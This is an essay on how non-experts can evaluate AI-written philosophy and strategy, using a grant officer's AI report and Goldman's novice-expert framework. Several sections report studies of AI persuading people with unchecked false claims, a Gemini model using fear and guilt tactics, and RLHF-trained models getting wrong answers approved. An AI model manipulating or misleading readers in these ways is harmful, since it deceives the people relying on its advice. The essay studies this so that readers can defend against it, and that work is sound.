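# How people can judge AI philosophical and strategic work that exceeds their own expertise

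## What has to be judged, and why there is no answer key

AI systems now write philosophical essays and strategic advice for many people who have no training in those subjects. A *novice* in a field is someone who must judge work in it without the training to assess it fully. The *novice–expert problem* is how a novice can reasonably decide which apparent expert to trust. People face it whenever they see a doctor or hire an engineer, but in those cases results tend to help them judge, such as whether the patient recovers or the bridge stands. Much philosophy and strategy never gets tested by results, so a novice who has to act on it needs some other way to tell good work from bad.

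Plenty of AI-written philosophy is already in circulation. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran 11,954 published papers through MELD, an open-source program that scores how machine-like each fragment of a text looks. He set the cut-off so that MELD would wrongly flag 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. MELD then flagged about 12% of the 2026 material as AI text. That figure covers text that AI edited as well as text it generated, so it may include papers that philosophers wrote themselves and used AI only to translate or polish.

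The 12% figure depends on how accurate the detector is. MELD's makers report that it catches 99.7% of AI text on their own test set. If it did as well here and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the true share of AI-processed text, *p*, would satisfy 0.997*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.12, which makes *p* about 11%. But Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker on the newest models. If it catches only 70% of their output, the same 12% implies a true share of nearly 16%. *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) reports his caution that the figure changes with the choice of detector and with the threshold.

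A different detector gives similar results on a different kind of text. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an analysis by three economists and management researchers, who ran the commercial detector Pangram on the abstracts of US philosophy dissertations and counted any abstract with more than 2% AI text. The share of such abstracts was 1.3% in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only about a quarter of the dissertations expected that year.

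These figures don't show whether the work is good, which editors now have to judge. A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, writing in *Strokovna revija*, published by the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, reports that the journal receives submissions that AI wrote mostly or entirely. If the best human and AI reviewers agree that such an article meets the journal's standards, he asks, why reject it? The question is fair, but it assumes that the reviewers can tell whether an article meets those standards.

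Some researchers want decision-makers to rely much more on AI thinking. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt invited essays on how AI might come to do such thinking well, and on what people would need before they could correctly trust its advice. He suggested proofs, audits and track records. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people understand and plan for the risks of AI itself. They expect that once models reach expert level at this, AI-assisted work might far exceed what people produce unaided. Much of that work would go to readers who could not have written it themselves.

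### The grant officer's report

Suppose a grant officer at a foundation that mostly funds rural clinics asks an AI system how the foundation could do the most good. She trained as an accountant and has never studied philosophy. She gets back a sixty-page answer, which concludes that the foundation should spend most of its budget on reducing risks to people in the far future.

Half of the report is philosophical and concerns why far-future people count. Stripped down, the argument is this:

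1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. Far more people may live in future centuries than are alive today.
3. Spending now can lower the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin those people's lives or keep them from ever living.
4. So the foundation should spend most of its budget on lowering such risks.

The other half is strategic. It contains a plan to move money from the clinics into pandemic early warning and AI safety research, with amounts, a timetable and estimates of how much each grant would reduce the danger.

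The officer can ask whether this piece of work is good, and also whether the system that produced it is a source worth trusting. The answers can differ, because a reliable source sometimes produces poor work and an unreliable one sometimes produces an excellent argument. Her judgment of the source is more reusable, since it will also help her with the next report, while her verdict on these sixty pages applies only to them.

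If the officer reads the arguments and assesses them herself, she is using *direct judgment*. If she assesses the work through facts about its source, such as its past accuracy or what other people think of it, she is using *indirect judgment*. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, makes nearly the same distinction in a post excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He writes that he has too little time, and too little understanding outside his own specialities, to evaluate every philosophical email or article entirely on its face, so it helps to have "evidence about the quality of the evidence", such as knowing that a respected colleague chose the words. Schwitzgebel concludes that journals should reject AI-written submissions. One can accept the distinction without rejecting AI-written work,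 and the officer has to, because an AI wrote the report she is judging.

### A proof that no one has read

Her trouble is not simply the length and difficulty of the work, as an example from mathematics shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge does not yet fully understand it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned in a footnote that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

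Mathematicians nevertheless know that the proof is correct. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small core program called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check the code for gaps. One day after the release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Several checkers in different programming languages had accepted it, so a bug in any one of them could not alone have let an error through. Two comparison tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it.

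People still had to judge whether Mathlib's definition really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. The definition is short enough for specialists to read and argue over, and the machine checked everything else. So work that no living reader can understand can still be safe to rely on, provided somebody has a way to check it.

The officer has no such check. She could ask a logician to put the four-line argument into Lean, and the kernel would settle whether line 4 follows from the other three as the logician had written them, but not whether welfare matters equally across the centuries. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions *conceptual*. A conceptual question has no correct answer that anyone can realistically get at and no agreed method of settling it, yet people can still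 make progress on it by considering arguments. The paper's standard examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. It classes the Riemann hypothesis as non-conceptual because, although nobody knows whether it is true, everybody agrees on what would count as a proof.

Many practical subjects mix the two kinds. As Cooper and colleagues point out, mathematics can settle whether a set of requirements for a voting rule is consistent, but not which requirements the rule ought to meet. The strategic half of the officer's report also mixes them. How fast an early-warning system detects a new virus is empirical. How much the system lowers the chance of human extinction is also empirical in principle, but she will not live to see the data, and nobody will see what would have happened without the grant. Philosophy lacks even this late feedback, and, as Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like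 philosophy*, a consensus among philosophers is not the same as a right answer.

A recommendation can depend on a number that nobody can check. Suppose the report contains estimates that 100 trillion people could live in the future and that the proposed grants would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Multiplying the two gives 100,000 lives saved in expectation, against, say, 2,000 if the money stays with the clinics. If the reduction is one in a trillion instead, the expected figure for the grants falls to 100, and the clinics save twenty times as many lives. An accountant can check the multiplication, which is the part of the calculation least likely to be wrong, but nobody has observations that could distinguish between the two probabilities.

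### What "good" can mean

Asking whether the philosophical half is good is really asking several things, and the answers need not agree.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The four-line argument is not valid, because someone could accept lines 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion on the grounds that the foundation has made promises to its clinics, or that the clinics do more good per dollar. To be valid, the argument needs at least two more premises: that the foundation should put its money where it does the most good, and that its money does the most good when spent on reducing far-future risks. Once these are written down, the officer may find that her disagreement is with one of them.

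But one can make nearly any argument valid by adding premises, and the hard part is judging whether the premises are true. Line 2 is partly a matter of demography and astronomy, but line 1 is a moral claim that no survey or experiment will settle.

*Originality* matters very little to the officer, though it matters a great deal to a journal, because a sound case for far-future people is no worse for being old. She also couldn't judge originality without knowing what others have published. *Coverage of objections* matters far more to her because she is about to act. If the report leaves out a strong objection, the foundation could waste its budget and several districts could lose their clinics.

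The *truth of the conclusion* is what she would most like to know. Valid reasoning from true premises would guarantee it, but bad reasoning does not rule it out, since the foundation might be right to switch its spending for reasons that appear nowhere in the sixty pages. So she can show that the report is poor philosophy and still not know whether the foundation should switch.

Cooper and colleagues think that on conceptual questions, arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Their example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for welfare. One objection is that it breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. Whether or not utilitarianism is true, people can agree that this is a sensible objection to an unrestricted version of the theory, and that it is nearly irrelevant if the author has restricted the theory to finite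 cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that their view is hard to justify theoretically. They instead point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. That seems right, but it describes agreement among people with philosophical training, which the officer does not have.

Two further qualities apply across this list. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so a certified mass of code is not one. Many mathematicians can do without that insight when they need only the theorem, because the checker substitutes for their understanding. The officer has no such substitute, and if she cannot explain to her board why the clinics should lose their money, she can offer them little besides the system's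 reputation. The other quality belongs mostly to strategy. Cotton-Barratt describes plans that are smart but not wise, in which each clever step fits the one before it but the plan as a whole no longer serves the original goal. An officer who checks the strategic half one page at a time could approve every page of such a plan.

### How a judge falls short

The officer may be unable to follow the argument, for example when the report turns to formal theories of how to compare populations of different sizes. With a human author, she would probably assume that the passage made sense and that the fault was hers. One pseudonymous philosopher, commenting below the Daily Nous post on Schwitzgebel, noticed this habit only after reading a difficult passage from Claude and having no confidence that there was anything in it to understand. Deep reasoning and confused reasoning can look identical to someone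 who can follow neither. At least the officer knows that she is stuck, and can ask for a plainer version or for help.

It is worse when she follows the argument but misses the error, because then nothing prompts her to ask questions. According to line 1, the welfare of people who will live at some time matters as much as ours. According to line 3, it is also a loss if a catastrophe keeps people from ever living. But one can believe that every future person matters equally and still deny that never existing harms anyone, since there is then no one to be harmed. The argument needs a further premise, that a world with more happy people in it is better for that reason, which philosophers have disputed for decades. Without it, the case for preventing extinction is much weaker. The sentences are already short and the words ordinary, so a plainer version would not help much and might make the error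 easier to miss.

The report may also omit something important. Suppose it replies well to six objections but doesn't mention a seventh, which is that if one simply multiplies probabilities by numbers of people, a large enough future can outweigh any present need, however tiny the chance of affecting it. Critics take this as a sign that something is wrong with the multiplication as a guide to action. The objection bears directly on the 100,000 expected lives, but the officer could not discover the omission by checking each sentence in the report for errors. She would have to know what people outside the report have argued. A professional philosopher would probably notice this omission at once, but might miss an equally serious one in the pages on pandemics, where he is the novice.

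## Reading the work itself without expertise

Finding some of the faults in the officer's report takes patience but no training in philosophy. Accountants may be better at it than most people, because much of the work resembles an audit.

### What she can check alone

She can check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, as with the four-line argument. Suppose the strategic half contains this argument: a new virus does most of its damage before anyone notices it, early-warning systems shorten that period, so early warning is the best use of the foundation's pandemic money. Someone could accept both premises and still prefer to spend the money on vaccines. The officer doesn't need to know any virology to see that the argument lacks a comparison between the two. She can then look for that comparison in the rest of the sixty pages, and if it isn't there, she has found a real fault.

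She can also check whether a word keeps the same meaning throughout. Suppose that on page 8 the AI system uses "catastrophe" to mean any event that kills at least ten million people, and estimates a 20% chance of one this century. On page 31 it multiplies that 20% by the loss of all future generations, which only an event that ended humanity would cause. If one catastrophe in a thousand is that bad, the right figure is 0.02%, and the benefit on page 31 is a thousand times too large. Philosophers call this *equivocation*, and accountants see it when a company changes what counts as revenue from one year to the next. To catch it, she can pick the half-dozen words that matter most to the conclusion, write down what each means where it first appears, and substitute that definition wherever the word appears again.

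Checking sources is slower. A cited work may not exist, or may not contain the quoted words. Even a genuine quotation can misrepresent its author, because philosophers tend to state an opponent's case as strongly as they can before attacking it, so the reader should read the page around it. She can check a random sample instead of every citation. If the report has 120 citations and six are fabricated, a sample of 20 has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 40 has about a 92% chance. She should also check the citations on which the conclusion most depends.

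Finally, she can check whether the report answers the obvious objections. It helps to list her own objections before reading, because afterwards the ones in the report will seem like the natural ones. Suppose she writes down that donors gave their money for rural clinics. If the report's only reply is that the size of the future outweighs such concerns, it just repeats its conclusion. A real reply would explain why the donors' wishes don't bind the foundation, or accept that they do and limit the plan to unrestricted funds.

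### What only a specialist can check

She cannot check much of the rest herself. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the specialists' field and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them, either at once or later.

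A lay reader can easily recognise some esoteric statements because she doesn't understand them, such as a claim that no ranking of populations satisfies a certain set of axioms. Others are harder to recognise because they use plain words. For example, only someone who knows the attempts could confirm that "attempts to answer this objection have mostly failed."

The distinction is less clear in philosophy. Even specialists can't look up whether a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives (line 1 of the argument). They mostly differ from her in knowing the debate, including which objections people have raised, which replies have run into trouble, and what else someone who accepts line 1 would have to believe. Goldman allows for experts in this weaker sense, who know the existing arguments and the main opinions of them, whether or not their own conclusions are right. She probably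 needs this kind of expertise most for the philosophical half. Her own opinion of line 1 still counts for something, though she holds it without knowing what its best critics would say.

### Watching who answers better

Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot assess the esoteric statements can still learn something by watching two experts argue. If the first always has a rebuttal to the second's evidence, and the second never rebuts any of the first's, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even though the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. An expert who knows more is more likely to be right. Although the novice starts by listening to the arguments, this is indirect judgment, because she assesses the people making them.

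Quick, smooth answers may suggest that a speaker has already thought the matter through, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

The problem is much worse when the writer is an AI. In the grant report, the system chose, worded and answered the objections itself, so it wins every exchange whether or not it has the better case. The officer could have another system argue for the clinics, as researchers do in experiments on AI debate, but then both sides will have an answer to everything. Goldman's sign works on people because someone who doesn't know the field eventually runs out of answers. A language model rarely does, and it can reply as fluently to an objection that refutes it as to one that rests on a misreading.

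The officer can still use part of the method. She can check which of the objection's premises the reply denies. If the reply neither denies a premise nor shows that the objection proves less than it seems to, it hasn't answered the objection. She can also put follow-up questions to the system and compare its answers with the sixty pages. Suppose it defends line 1 on the grounds that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant, while a table on page 44 counts a life in 2100 as worth a tenth of a life today. She can see that these conflict without knowing any philosophy. An unexplained contradiction is good evidence against the report, but finding none is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a good writer can be consistent and wrong.

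### How much it means to be convinced

Suppose the officer reads the whole report and finds it convincing. How much should that raise her confidence that the main argument is *sound*, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true?

A reader who finds an argument convincing can use the *likelihood ratio* to work out how confident to be that it is sound. This ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. She multiplies her earlier odds by the ratio to get her new odds. Suppose she starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and that 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones convince her. The likelihood ratio of her being convinced is 0.80/0.40, or 2, so her odds become 2 to 1, a confidence of about 67%.

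If a more persuasive writer convinces her with 95% of sound arguments and 85% of unsound ones, the ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and her confidence should rise to only 53%. She may feel surer than she did with the first writer, even though she has learned almost nothing about whether the argument is sound.

Doubt can remain informative even when conviction no longer is. The first writer fails to convince her with 20% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, so when she is unconvinced, her confidence should fall from 50% to 25%. The second writer's figures are 5% and 15%, which have the same ratio and so lead to the same drop. The exact match is an accident of these invented numbers. Doubt is also rarer with the second writer: if half the arguments she reads are sound, she will be unconvinced by 40% of the first writer's arguments but only 10% of the second's. So if a step in a very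 persuasive report still looks wrong to her, she should take that seriously.

### What experiments on persuasion have found

AI systems have become very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

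The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people were persuaded, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants barely noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot as true ones were.

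If true and false claims persuade about equally well, the likelihood ratio of being persuaded is close to 1, so someone persuaded by sixty pages full of facts has learned little about whether they are true. The experiments concerned facts about public policy, though, and a reader might be better at spotting a bad inference than a false statistic. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports similar results from studies in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, and the facts the others used were not always true.

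The ratio also depends on which system wrote the text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A writer with better arguments would also convince more people, so this result isn't by itself a reason for the officer to trust Claude less. She needs to know how much more often a model convinces her when it is right than when it is wrong, and an overall persuasion score doesn't measure that.

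A reader also can't protect herself just by looking for manipulative language. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a company study of 10,101 people, some of whom talked with a Gemini model that tried to influence them, while a control group read information cards. When told to manipulate people, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. When given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, it used them in 8.8%, yet some people's beliefs still shifted. The frequency of these tactics did not reliably predict how well the model succeeded.

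AI's persuasive effects have limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies occur outside them.

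I would be reassured by this about elections more than about the grant.

The officer asked for the argument and has set aside time to read it, so her situation is much closer to that of the people in the single open conversation. The fading may help her if she can postpone the decision, but the effect of good arguments fades too, so she should keep a note of her reasons.

### Training that rewards approval

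An older experiment suggested that training itself can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to score well with the second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators a long passage, a question about it and a model's argument, and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In another test, ten students had ten minutes to judge computer programs. The training barely changed the models' accuracy, but approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the passage test and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6%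 to 47.9%.

Before the training, evaluators could often spot a wrong answer from the argument itself, for example when a model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. Suppose that half of all answers were correct, and that evaluators approved 80% of the correct ones both before and after the first version of the training. An approved answer would then have had a 66% chance of being correct before the training and a 55% chance after it.

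However, the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages very short. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, and the model that predicted ratings was given no passage at all. Training a model that cannot find the right answer mostly teaches it to sound right. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repair the other two set-ups or repeat the study with human readers.

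So the 2024 result is poor evidence that ordinary training produces misleading writers, but it is still useful evidence about readers. They approved those wrong answers, often when they had the means to check them on the same screen.

### Obscurity and prior belief

The evaluators could at least follow what they read. Readers who can't may give the author too much credit. Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that people often judge writing they don't understand to be profound, because they trust the author and assume there must be something in it. He thinks this can spread through a whole community, as admirers' praise gives others more reason to admire. Some readers give an AI system less benefit of the doubt than they would give a famous philosopher, but that may change as AI systems become known for proofs that nobody can read.

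If the officer can't understand a passage, she can cross it out and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, she can ignore the passage. If it doesn't, she can ask for the same point in plain words with a concrete example, then check that the plain version still supports the next step, because a clear paraphrase may be a different and weaker argument.

Her own beliefs also affect what convinces her. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that Goldman assumes a competent, unbiased novice, while real people more readily accept messages that fit what they already think. This habit protects them from much nonsense. But an officer who has spent ten years funding clinics may find the objections to the report stronger than they are, and a trustee excited about AI may make the opposite mistake. Both should apply the same checks to the case for keeping the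 clinics.

### A reading procedure

It probably helps to read the report as an advocate's brief, even if nobody asked the system to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 UK policy issues in which telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label did little. But a warning that makes a reader equally suspicious of good and bad arguments hardly improves her judgment. She also needs checks that bad arguments are more likely to fail, and she can do them in this order:

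1. Before opening the report, write down how likely you think its conclusion is, and your best objections to it.
2. Restate the main argument in ten lines or fewer. Mark each step that someone could reject while accepting everything above it.
3. Write down the meaning of the key terms and substitute those meanings wherever the terms return.
4. Check the sources that matter most, and a random sample of the others.
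5. Find the reply to each of your objections and note which premise of the objection it denies.
6. List the claims you could not check, and separate those that a specialist could check from those that nobody can.
7. Wait a few days if you can, then reread your ten lines instead of the report. If you have become more confident, name the checked step that changed your mind. If you can't name one, go back to your original estimate and take the list of unchecked claims to a specialist.

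## Judging the source by outside signs

After these checks, the officer still has a list of claims that only a specialist could assess, and some that nobody can. She has to rely on someone for these. Goldman argues that a layperson who doesn't have an expert's reasons can still have her own reasons to think that the expert's are good. For example, a juror who didn't see the crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. Goldman was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind because she doesn't have the expert's reasons.

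Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between experts who disagree:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who know the field, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The officer has already tried the first. Goldman thinks the fifth may be the best, but much of philosophy has no results for the officer to check. That leaves the middle three, which were designed for people and need some adapting for an AI system.

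Sometimes one fact about a source is enough to reject what it says. In one of Goldman's examples, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. An AI system, too, can describe things it had no way to observe. If the report describes how last year's pandemic grants turned out, but the system had no access to the web or to the foundation's files, the officer can cross out that passage without knowing anything about pandemics.

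### Appraisals and credentials

Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because the examiners certify that a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are its scores on standard tests, reviews by outside researchers, and journals' decisions to publish its work.

An AI's score on one task predicts its performance on other tasks less reliably than a person's score does. A person who can mark ethics exams can surely find a quotation in a book. Matthew Braham, a commenter at Daily Nous, had Claude mark 49 answers to an ethics exam question and judged that it did better than he had. But when another commenter gave Claude a 700-page poem and asked where a certain couplet appeared, it made up book and line numbers. Kenny Easwaran pointed out in the same discussion that failure at one task doesn't show that a model will fail at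 tasks that seem harder to us. It is just as risky to infer from success at one task that a model will succeed at another, so brilliant results in mathematics are weak evidence that a model's work in ethics is good.

The officer should also check which model the appraisal covered. A doctor who qualified ten years ago is still the same person, but developers replace their models every few months. A product may also combine a model with search tools and instructions that no reviewer tested.

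Publication is a better credential for philosophy. Philosophers who want to know which arguments are currently taken seriously almost always turn to written work, especially work that has passed through academic channels (Prindle Institute, 2026). But reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued, and these may still have false conclusions (Grundmann, *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*). If a good journal accepted the philosophical half of the report, the officer would learn that specialists thought the argument worth discussing, but much less about whether to stop funding the clinics.

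### The developer's interests

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose that both groups tested equally good drugs and that the nonprofit studies were always right. Then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, but the company studies gave one to only five of those. They passed the other 33 and all 62 of the better drugs, so the likelihood ratio of a pass from a company is 1 ÷ (33/38), or about 1.15. An unfavourable conclusion from a company would be decisive, since on these assumptions only bad drugs got one. The real gap may partly reflect companies testing more promising drugs, but in general a source's statement tells you more when it goes against the source's interests.

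An AI system's developer has commercial interests, even though the system itself has no salary to protect. The developer chooses the training text and the standards for rating answers. It may also add instructions that users can't see, and it often publishes the test scores that serve as the system's credentials.

These interests could bias the report in different directions. A company that sells subscriptions gains from answers that please its customers, and an answer meant to please this customer would probably have praised the clinics. That counts slightly in the report's favour. But the plan also gives money to AI safety research, and AI companies employ people in that field and sell model access to others in it. So the officer should be more suspicious of that part of the plan than of the part on pandemics.

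She can test for flattery herself by asking the system the same question in several fresh conversations, changing only who she says is asking, such as a funder of clinics, an AI safety charity or a donor to animal shelters. If the system tells each asker that their favourite cause does the most good, she can largely ignore the recommendation. A consistent answer is less informative, because this test would not reveal a bias that affects every answer equally.

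Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, because the other experts she might consult have it too. The same problem arises with AI. If the leading developers train on similar books and websites, any slant in how those sources treat future generations may appear in all their models. Asking a rival company's model would then not reveal it.

### When several models agree

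Suppose the officer asks a second AI system whether the report's main argument is sound, and it says yes, as the first system did. How much more confident in the argument should the second answer make her?

Goldman answers with the likelihood ratio. For two endorsements it is the product of two factors:

*(how much likelier the first endorsement is if the argument is sound) × (how much likelier the second is if the argument is sound, given that the first source has already endorsed it)*

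Suppose the first model's endorsement of an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the second model is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, its endorsement multiplies the ratio by another 3, for a total of 9. But if the second model endorses 95% of the sound arguments the first has endorsed and 90% of the unsound ones, its endorsement multiplies the ratio by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for a total of about 3.2.

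| What the second model does | Second factor | Total ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, with independent errors | 3 | 9 | 90% |
| Agrees, but always copies the first | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Agrees, and follows the first in 95% of sound and 90% of unsound cases | 1.06 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Disagrees, though it usually follows as in the row above | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |

The second model in the last row rarely disagrees with the first, but it does so in 10% of unsound cases and only 5% of sound ones. Its agreement raises the officer's confidence by one point, while its disagreement lowers it by 15. So when she consults several similar models, she should spend most of her time on the one that disagrees.

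Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. Ten independent endorsements with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to 59,049, which is near certainty. But if the ten models are similar, and each one after the first multiplies the ratio by only about 1.06, the total is about 5.

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are as accurate as he is, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right.

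The sources don't need to copy each other for this to happen. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each 90% reliable. One person uses the first method and says a particular bird is female. Millions use the second and say it is male. If nobody misapplies a method, the millions count for no more than the one, even if each discovered the method alone. AI models resemble the millions to some degree, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar techniques. They may make the same mistake without any contact.

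Barnett's test is whether one could have predicted the second opinion from the first. Before the officer opens the second system, she can apply a version of this test by asking how likely that system would be to agree if the argument were bad. If she thinks it would almost certainly agree anyway, its agreement gives her almost no evidence that the argument is good. The test also covers a system that searches the web and reports the majority view. Its report is useful to someone who hasn't seen the sources, but it shouldn't be counted as an additional independent opinion.

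A second opinion can depend on the first and still be useful, if the person giving it actually checks the first. In another of Barnett's cases, a student called Beth gets five out of six true-or-false logic problems right. Chad copies her answers but checks them first, and catches half of her mistakes. Out of 60 problems, Beth gets 50 right. If Chad never changes a correct answer, he corrects five of her mistakes and leaves five. Their answers then match on 55 problems and are right on 50 of those, or 91%, compared with 83% for Beth alone. If Chad had worked independently and been as accurate as Beth, a matching answer would be right 96% of the time.

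This suggests giving a second model only the ten-line argument, without the first system's verdict, and asking it for the weakest step. Asking "Do you agree?" invites it to go along with the first system. A model from another developer is probably the better choice, though it may still make the same errors.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can carry weight even when it depends on someone else's. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unpersuasive. He also gives a qualified defence of "going by the numbers", or siding with the larger group of experts.

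A follower's agreement with a guru can be some evidence that the guru is right, because people often choose their gurus with care. Barnett discusses an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after deciding that she is good at logic. His copying then seems to be evidence for the answer, because it shows that someone has assessed Beth and judged her competent.

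Barnett replies that this depends on what we knew beforehand. If we didn't know whether Chad would approve of Beth, we couldn't have predicted that he would agree with her, so his agreement was never fully dependent and adds something. If we already knew that he approved of her, his copied answer adds nothing, and we would have just as much reason to trust Beth if he had missed the exam.

This reply seems right, and it is consistent with Goldman's formula. Under the formula, a follower's agreement carries no weight only if he is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. A careful follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right, so his agreement carries some weight. Coady is therefore right to reject a blanket rule against counting followers, but the officer still has to ask how they came to agree.

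His point also helps less with AI models than with people. When two models agree, it is usually because they had similar training, and neither has assessed the other. A developer may have trained a new model on an older one's answers because the older one did well in tests, but then the evidence is those tests, which the officer can look at directly.

Coady himself uses economists' work on *information cascades* to show what is right in Goldman's view. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. After a few people make the same choice, the next person may reasonably follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, and from then on each new choice adds no information. Something similar could happen if AI systems search the web for expert opinion and find articles that earlier systems wrote.

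Goldman mentions the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we should presume experts to be independent until we learn otherwise, but rejects it because people in the same field so often share influences. This reason applies even more strongly to AI models.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

Schwitzgebel treats authorship as another outside sign in the Daily Nous post, where he argues against AI-written submissions. He thinks human experts reason better than language models, and that their word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. A philosopher who picks "harm" instead of "loss" may be avoiding a difficulty she couldn't immediately describe. He doesn't think she can restore this sensitivity by approving an AI draft, because she would easily accept a nearly right word when reading, without the search that writing requires. He thinks authorship would count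 as evidence even if an AI could have produced the same words.

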